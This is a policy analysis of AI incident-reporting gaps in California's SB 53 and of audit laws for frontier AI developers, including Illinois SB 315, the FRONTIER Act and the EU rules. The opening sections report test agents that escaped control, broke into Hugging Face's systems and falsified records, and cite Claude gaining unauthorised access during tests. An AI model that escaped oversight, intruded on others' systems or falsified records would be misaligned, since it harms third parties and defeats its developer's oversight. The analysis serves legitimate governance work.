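- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

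In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had reported a death, an injury or damage close to a catastrophic scale. The deception clause comes closest to applying, since some agents falsified records, but the developer first judges whether the risk has materially grown and has little reason to decide that it has.

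An earlier draft of the bill was broader. According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and theft of model weights even if nobody was harmed. Legislators narrowed the bill that September to address opponents' concerns, and the quotations in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) show that the narrower wording became law.

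This gap undermines the law's main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people unprotected. The law is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but these assessments are a poor substitute for reports of what has happened.

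#### Two other definitions

A legislator could add a fifth kind of incident to the law. One option, adapted from the July draft, depends on loss:

> A frontier model acts outside its developer's control and kills or injures someone, or damages their money or property.

The other depends on what the model did, whether or not it caused a loss:

> A frontier model, whether on sale, in internal use or under test, bypasses a login or other technical barrier on someone else's computer system without being told to attack that system.

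| Event | SB 53 now | Loss definition | Break-in definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Probably | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a hospital's network and changes nothing | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A shopping agent spends $40 on something the customer never asked for | No | Arguably | No |
| A criminal tells a model to attack a bank, which loses $50,000 | No | Probably not | No |
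| Agents break into their own developer's servers | Probably not | Only if they do damage | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and no harm has followed yet | No | No | No |

The loss definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, although lawyers could argue about whether the cost of cleaning up after an intruder counts as damage to property. Its main problem is that it would require too many trivial reports. If agents make a million purchases a day and one in 10,000 is something the customer never wanted, developers would have to file 36,500 reports a year with the state. A minimum loss of $100,000 would remove nearly all of these. But to know whether it had to report, a developer would need to find out how much the victim had spent, and the victim may not want to tell them.

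The break-in definition avoids that calculation. It would cover the intrusion and the four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It leaves out attacks that a person ordered, so it would not overwhelm Cal OES with reports of ordinary cybercrime. It would still cover some trivial cases, such as an agent that tries a default password on a neighbour's printer.

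Existing searches give a rough idea of how many reports to expect. Anthropic's searches found only those four serious incidents, while METR has documented 44 of various kinds across the major developers. Neither counted minor break-ins, so the number of reports would be higher, but probably closer to hundreds a year than tens of thousands. Before voting, legislators could ask each developer to apply the proposed wording to last year's logs and report the count confidentially.

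The break-in definition is the better addition. Neither draft covers stolen weights, so the legislature should also restore that part of the July wording. Perhaps it should apply only to weights that leave the company, so that an employee who opens the wrong folder doesn't trigger a report.

Changing the definition would not have made OpenAI notice the attack sooner. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. SB 53's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. Cal OES also accepts reports from the public, so under a broader definition a victim could report an attack if it knew that an AI model was responsible.

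#### The recommendation

The finding is that a large intrusion by AI agents triggered no mandatory report in California. The recommendation has the same five parts as before.

1. **Cause.** The definition requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk.
2. **Body with the power to act.** Only the legislature can change the definition. The state's technology department must review some of the law's definitions every year, but only those of frontier models and their developers, so advice sent there would go nowhere.
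3. **Exact change.** Add the break-in definition as a fifth kind of incident, and cover the theft of weights whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. **Cost.** If there are 200 reports a year, and each takes the developer twenty hours and Cal OES ten, the developers will spend 4,000 hours between them and the state will need about one more full-time official.
5. **Sign that it worked.** Cal OES learns of at least nine in ten qualifying incidents before the press does. The number of reports alone would be a bad measure, because zero could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

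There is very good evidence that the law missed this incident, but only weak evidence that reports to Cal OES would make later incidents less likely, since nobody has tried it. The recommendation can still be fairly strong because the change is cheap and the legislature can reverse it.

Reporting such incidents to California would still be useful, although opponents could argue that other laws already deal with them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit filed four months after an incident can punish a company, but it comes too late to warn the next victim. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. If a developer has already written a report for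 Europe, sending California a copy would take very little extra work.

### Recommendations that depend on each other

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a mark-up for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. Khan concludes that the obligations form a sequence, although they look like a list, and that they have prerequisites OpenAI does not spell out.

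| What the blueprint asks for | What has to exist first |
|---|---|
| Public reports on safety | Required contents, and someone to settle disputes over redactions; companies' existing reports offer templates |
| Incident reports | A definition, a deadline, a recipient and rules on confidentiality |
| Yearly outside audits | Common standards and a pool of qualified auditors |
| A federal evaluation before release | Test methods, specialist staff and secure computers |
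| A ban on government use of unevaluated models | A recognised evaluation that every developer can get |
| An end to state laws on the same risks | A federal system that already works |

Congress could cancel state laws quickly, but setting up a federal system would take years. If the state laws ended in 2027 and the federal system began working in 2030, nobody would enforce either kind of rule for three years. California's SB 53 has faults, but it is already in force. Even one definition can delay a whole system. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that, four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as reportable.

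Khan's criticism is slightly unfair to OpenAI, whose text does propose building up the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in stages. The text also says that Congress should override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean either once Congress has passed the law or once the system works. Congress could settle this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI has, for example, completed ten evaluations on time.

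The pre-release evaluation has the same problem. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. If CAISI could test twelve models a year and developers produced twenty, eight would be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

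Khan also questions whether audits need a private industry. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, and Khan concedes that CAISI would have to compete with the companies on pay. Either approach is workable, but Congress has to choose one before requiring yearly audits, because training private auditors and hiring civil servants are different projects.

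An auditor with several recommendations can draw up a table like the one above in half an hour. If a recommendation depends on something nobody is building, the auditor should either remove it or add a recommendation to build the missing piece.

### Common faults in recommendations

"Stakeholders should strengthen oversight" is a weak recommendation because it doesn't specify who should do what. The problem is harder to spot when nobody is responsible for just one step. OpenAI's blueprint lets developers make "appropriate" redactions to their safety reports, but, as Khan notes, nobody is assigned to decide whether a disputed redaction is appropriate. The developer would decide by default. An author can check for this problem by putting a job title next to every verb in the recommendation.

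A report's recommendations can go further than its evidence supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers three questions to ask: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim? For example, someone might cite the laboratory biology trial with novices to advise developers to drop their biological safeguards. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models, so it supports running a larger trial with newer ones, but not removing safeguards.

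A company's policy advice can serve its own business. The blueprint defines safety as protection from catastrophes, which leaves out fraud, discrimination and privacy. Khan calls this definition defensible, because catastrophes do the worst harm, but also convenient for a company that sells products to the public. OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents covered only "deployed models", so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test the following month. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

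OpenAI's August request for a broader duty to report is still a good idea, even though large companies can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't. Auditors have interests too, so a testing company that recommends more testing deserves the same scrutiny. Readers can ask what the author would lose if people followed the advice, and whether anyone with the opposite interest agrees with it.

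They can do this only if authors disclose their interests, including those that arise after the work is done. *Trust but Verify* lists its contributors' later employers. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, the office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

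## Writing audits into law

Most AI developers can still refuse an audit, and a company that accepts one can ignore the auditor's advice. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Anyone drafting an audit law has to decide whom to audit, how often, against what standard, who may conduct the audits, what auditors can see and publish, and what happens when a company does badly. A mistake on one of these points can make the rest ineffective. New York City let employers decide for themselves whether its hiring law covered them, and few published an audit. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), cites that law as probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT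 has set out eight factors for effective assessment, and warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### What legislators have passed

The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to an outline by Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology.

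California has passed rules for auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws that the campaign group testified on. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill.

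Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year.

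| Measure | Who is assessed, and how often | Against what | Who may assess | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue; every year | The developer's own safety framework | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer | Summary and redacted report | Signed; audits start on 1 January 2028 |
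| California SB 813 | Nobody yet | Standards still to be written | IVOs | Nothing yet | Signed; governor has ordered faster implementation |
| California AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | State rules on independence, transparency and integrity | Only auditors on the register | The register | Signed; governor has ordered faster implementation |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | To be studied | To be studied | The commission's advice | Enacted; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
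| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' riskiest models; when the company assesses a model's risks | The code's rules for rigorous evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators whom the company appoints | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users; at least yearly | The Act's duties, and any codes the platform has signed | An independent firm that the platform chooses and pays | Audit report and the platform's response | In force; first reports appeared in late 2024 |

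None of these measures would require an audit of the school chatbot. Its maker is too small to be covered by the Illinois measure and doesn't run a large platform. If the company hired someone to check its compliance with California law, AB 1405 would regulate that auditor, but the company could choose not to hire one.

### Promises and bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, six large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. They agreed to set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its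 promise by giving a specialist team access for six months, and another by paying its usual consultants for a week. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the criticism is correct.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version would first have to define who counts as an auditor, or companies could meet a legal duty with the same week of consultancy. A June executive order is also voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after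 postponement last month* (2026).

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, had already questioned whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight.

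The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill would set up two kinds of check, and the largest developers would undergo both (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

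| | Compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
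| Assessor | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| First recipient | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and a Commerce official, at the same time |
| Start | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first licence goes to an IVO with capacity |

Requiring ongoing assessments only once the department has licensed its first auditor avoids mandating an audit that nobody can carry out. But if the department never licenses an auditor, the requirement never takes effect.

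### Whom to audit, and how often

Revenue is an attractive threshold because it appears in a company's accounts and spares start-ups. However, a company's sales may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. Suppose a laboratory raises $4 billion from investors, spends half on training and has no product. It could be using a very capable model internally, but neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would require an audit.

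The federal thresholds could also become outdated, because the bill lets officials raise them but not lower them. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, a level that costs $1.6 billion to reach today will cost $200 million in three years, well below the spending threshold. A better rule would drop the revenue requirement for companies that spend heavily on AI and let officials adjust the spending threshold in both directions.

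All these thresholds are meant to identify companies that might cause a catastrophe. CDT has warned that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). For ordinary systems, legislators could base the duty to audit on how people use the product. For example, a state could forbid its schools to buy a chatbot for pupils without a recent audit, even if the seller is small.

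Yearly audits work reasonably well for things that change slowly, such as staffing and procedures. They let auditors plan their work and companies budget for it. But if an audit ends in January and the developer releases a much stronger model in February, the auditors may not examine it for eleven months. A law can require an extra audit after a major release, although a developer could avoid this by splitting one large upgrade into several small ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would decide how often to report, within the six-month limit. This is more flexible, but an IVO might report often because it charges by the day, or rarely because it fears losing its client.

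### The developer's promises or a public standard

Illinois and the compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act hold developers to their own frameworks, which favours developers that promise little. Penalties for broken promises make this worse. Suppose one developer promises 30 days of testing for each model and tests for 28, while another promises "appropriate testing" and tests for a week. The auditor has to report a deviation at the first company but may find none at the second. Company lawyers will therefore recommend vaguer promises.

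Minimum requirements reduce this problem, and the FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce official set them for safety frameworks within 180 days. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These November recommendations are not yet law.

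IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would have a harder job, because they would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $2 trillion in benefits, and the IVO sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the model would easily pass a simple comparison, although many people would refuse to take that chance. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, but it gives the IVO little other guidance. Congress should set the maximum acceptable probability of a disaster itself, because an auditor can estimate the probability but has no special authority to decide what the public should accept.

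### Who may audit, and who licenses them

Illinois law requires an auditor to be independent and have appropriate experience (DLA Piper, 2026), but it does not create a licence. This approach is quick and lets new organisations enter the field. But no official examines auditors beforehand, so a poor one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

A register like California's adds a cheap safeguard, since the state knows who is doing audits and can remove people who break the rules. Being listed doesn't prove competence. Legislators who copy the idea should state clearly that only people who sell audits must register. Otherwise, a journalist or academic might need the state's permission to test a hiring tool and publish the results.

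Licensing lets the government test an auditor's competence in advance and revoke its licence later. But a licence can be too hard to get. Before licensing an IVO, the Commerce official would have to find every part of its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk. No audit plan can ensure that, because the developer controls the model. If the official took the words literally, no IVO could be licensed and ongoing assessments would never start. An auditor could meet a standard of "adequate to detect serious failures".

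The rule for revoking licences could also make audit reports less useful. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This discourages easy passes, but it also gives a nervous IVO a reason to list dozens of possible deficiencies so that it can point to one of them later. Readers would then struggle to find the few that matter. Liability can distort audits in a similar way. One commenter quoted in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, argued that auditors who can be liable for false assurance should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions.

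Independence is also hard to define. The FRONTIER Act does not define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether the phrase covers a consultancy that is a major customer of the developer but owns none of its shares. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found similar gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's example, a brother evaluates his sister's company. Their father has invested in the company and funds the brother's organisation through a charity, and during the evaluation the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

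A law can close most of these gaps by listing the relationships it covers, including family ties, job offers and donors' investments, and by setting how long before and after the audit they count. Removing an evaluator's wish to be invited back is harder and requires someone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. It sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing these companies. A levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board.

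The accounting board checks only a sample of audits, but an overseer of AI audits could examine part of every audit every year, because there are only about five frontier developers. Its inspectors might re-run twenty of the auditor's tests on the same saved model, trace forty records, and ask why the auditor left certain risks out. They would give auditors a reason to be accurate that doesn't depend on the client, as the engineers who re-measured factory emissions did in Gujarat.

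The accounting board's record also shows how hard the job is. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 39% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, this was more than two decades after the board's creation, in a field with settled rules and many thousands of qualified people. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, other professions built their systems of assurance over decades, usually in response to failures and crises. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and the history it describes is a reason to start early but also to expect the first AI audits to be uneven in quality.

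### Access to evidence, and what the public sees

Illinois gives auditors access to all necessary materials, provided they follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The FRONTIER Act would give compliance auditors access to unredacted documents, systems and staff, but the developer could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material, and could make auditors work on its premises.

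These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they would also make it harder for an overseer to check the audit. Inspectors check an audit by reading the auditor's working papers, and an auditor who couldn't take notes may have none. The bill requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the evidence behind the report. Auditors could instead store their working papers in a locked room or on a sealed server at the developer's offices, where only they and the overseer could open them.

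A law can require publication of a short verdict, a redacted audit report or the full report. A short verdict protects secrets but gives readers nothing to check, while a full report might help an attacker. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require redacted reports with summaries, which is a reasonable compromise if someone outside the company reads the full version. The federal bill is inconsistent about whether the government gets that version. One clause tells the developer to send the Commerce official the redacted audit report, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication from which the developer has cut something. Congress should keep the second clause and delete the first, or developers will argue that the government is entitled only to what the public gets.

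The bill handles the IVOs' reports better, because the Commerce official would receive them at the same time as the developer. The company could not negotiate softer wording before the government had read them.

### What follows a bad result

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." The mildest tool is publicity, which works on companies whose customers read audits and can switch providers. European platforms must also respond formally within a month of a report that is not fully positive, either by adopting the auditor's recommendations or by explaining why they won't.

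Maximum fines vary widely. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation of its audit and reporting rules and count each day as a new violation, so a 100-day breach could cost up to $100 million. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum is 6% of worldwide yearly revenue, or $600 million for the same company.

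Large fines for problems found in an audit can make developers less open with auditors. It would be better to fine a developer heavily for obstructing the audit or failing to fix a problem by the agreed date, and lightly or not at all for a problem it helped the auditor find.

Some audit findings need a faster response than a fine. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and would require companies to have a tested way of shutting their models down. This power would avoid waiting for a court, which might take weeks to act, but an official could use it on weak evidence or for political reasons. A legislator could let the order take effect at once but expire after, say, seven days unless a judge renews it. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings* that Governor Gavin Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, is planning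 an order that would let agencies start work on new AI rules before they pass.

### What the platform audits have shown

Europe's platform audits are the closest large-scale precedent, and Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois requirement to them. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, mostly large accounting firms. Several platforms still received a negative overall opinion in the first reports, published in late 2024, which is evidence that auditors don't always approve the clients who pay them.

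The overall opinions are less informative than they look because, under the EU's auditing rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breaks one duty therefore gets the same verdict as one that breaks twenty. Readers have to compare the conclusions on each duty, and even that is difficult because auditors set their own tests and thresholds. Auditors can easily verify that a platform has a contact point for users, but it is much harder to verify that it has properly assessed its effect on teenagers' mental health. The second task is closer to what an auditor of a frontier developer would have to do.

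The audits have not clearly led to enforcement either. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. The fine came from the Commission's own investigation, which began about a year before the first audit reports appeared. The audits may have led platforms to fix problems quietly, but there is no comparison group to show how much. A government that copies Article 37 should therefore expect to need its own investigators as well.

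### Britain's choice to build a profession first

On 3 September 2025, the UK's technology department, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which aims to strengthen the market for AI assurance but requires no audits. It addresses the quality of assurance work, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and a need for innovation. DSIT planned to bring together interested organisations to draft a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, as a step towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

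The reason for this order is that compulsory audits create demand whether or not anyone can do them well. Some of New York's bias auditors filled gaps in their data with random numbers. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and ad hoc, and discusses whether professionalising it would help. A certificate would at least let a school district tell a trained auditor from an untrained one.

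But few people will spend years training for work that no client has to buy. A voluntary profession also depends on continued political interest, and the UK government's website now marks the roadmap as published under a former government. Illinois combined the two approaches by requiring audits from a set date and giving auditors about eighteen months to prepare. That seems better than requiring audits at once or waiting for a profession to form, provided somebody pays for training in the meantime.

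### Public or private auditors

Government auditors don't depend on the developer for their next contract, and a law can give them the right to enter a company's offices. But governments have trouble recruiting specialists, and a government that wants its national companies to win, or has bought their products, may not welcome a damaging report. NIST did not publish its red-teaming study, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

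Private auditors can pay more and specialise, and several of them can examine the same company and disagree in public. Their main weakness is that the companies they audit are also their clients. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies chose. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and so risk depending on the companies they assess.

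Governments can combine public and private auditing. A public body could choose a private auditor for each developer, pay it from a levy and re-check part of its work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the levy would raise $25 million, enough for five audits at $4 million each and $5 million for the overseer. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on training. Government specialists could still run the tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear weapons. The think tank interface recommends a similar mix for Europe, with public money for private assessors and stronger government evaluators.

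Developers would lobby the public body, but citizens can see who runs it and challenge its decisions, which is much harder with a private contract.

### Too few auditors

Auditing frontier developers doesn't require a large workforce. If a thorough audit took twelve specialists a full year, auditing five developers would take 60 people. But few people both understand these models and have no recent ties to the companies that make them. To avoid shrinking the pool further, legislators could apply a cooling-off period only to audits of a person's former employer, and require people to sell any shares in AI companies before they audit another developer.

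Thousands of employers and schools use ordinary AI systems. Most audits of these systems involve more routine work, such as counting selections or tracing alerts, so ordinary training courses and a shared data format would help more than hiring researchers from AI laboratories.

### The cost to small firms

A $1 million audit would cost any developer covered by the Illinois law at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue, but it would cost a company with $5 million in revenue 20%. This difference is a strong argument for thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors use it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

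Exempting small firms completely would leave people unprotected from those firms' products. For the school chatbot, a state could pay for one audit and share it with every district that uses the same version. Large developers can also face duplicate costs if each state requires its own audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a partial solution. Illinois must designate federal audit rules that are equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers can then meet Illinois's audit requirements by following the federal rules.

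### False reassurance

Compulsory audits could leave the public worse off if weak reports make people trust AI systems more than they would have without an audit. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An Illinois audit could find that a developer fully followed its own framework, and a newspaper could misreport this as the state finding the developer's models safe.

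Supporters of audits reply that companies already publish their own assessments, so the alternative to an imperfect audit is usually to take the company's word. That is a good reply as long as the audit report states its limits and companies can't exaggerate what it found. A law could forbid developers to advertise a compliance audit as proof of safety. It should also prevent developers from using a good audit to avoid liability. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. A person harmed by a certified model would have had to overcome a defence based on a certificate that they had no part in and perhaps couldn't read in full.

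### Regulatory capture

Some people who warn of capture fear that developers will control their auditors. Rules on how auditors are paid and selected can reduce that risk. Others fear that large developers support audits to burden their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, and CDT has warned of "regulatory moats". OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act will strengthen this suspicion.

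The thresholds partly address this charge, because the Illinois law and the federal bill put audit costs on the largest companies and exempt most of their smaller competitors. But a large developer could gain a more lasting advantage by shaping the standards. If auditors test models with methods that one developer invented, using software that runs easily only on its own systems, every rival has to adapt.

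Companies often exert their influence through technical comments and private meetings, so legislators seldom see it happen. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes may well have improved the bill, since companies often know where a draft is unworkable.

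California's working groups under SB 813 will face the same pressure when they write the standards for IVOs. The state should publish the groups' members, who employs or funds them, and every draft a company submits. It should also limit developers and auditors together to a minority of the votes, because developers can profit from a weak standard and auditors from an unnecessarily complicated one.
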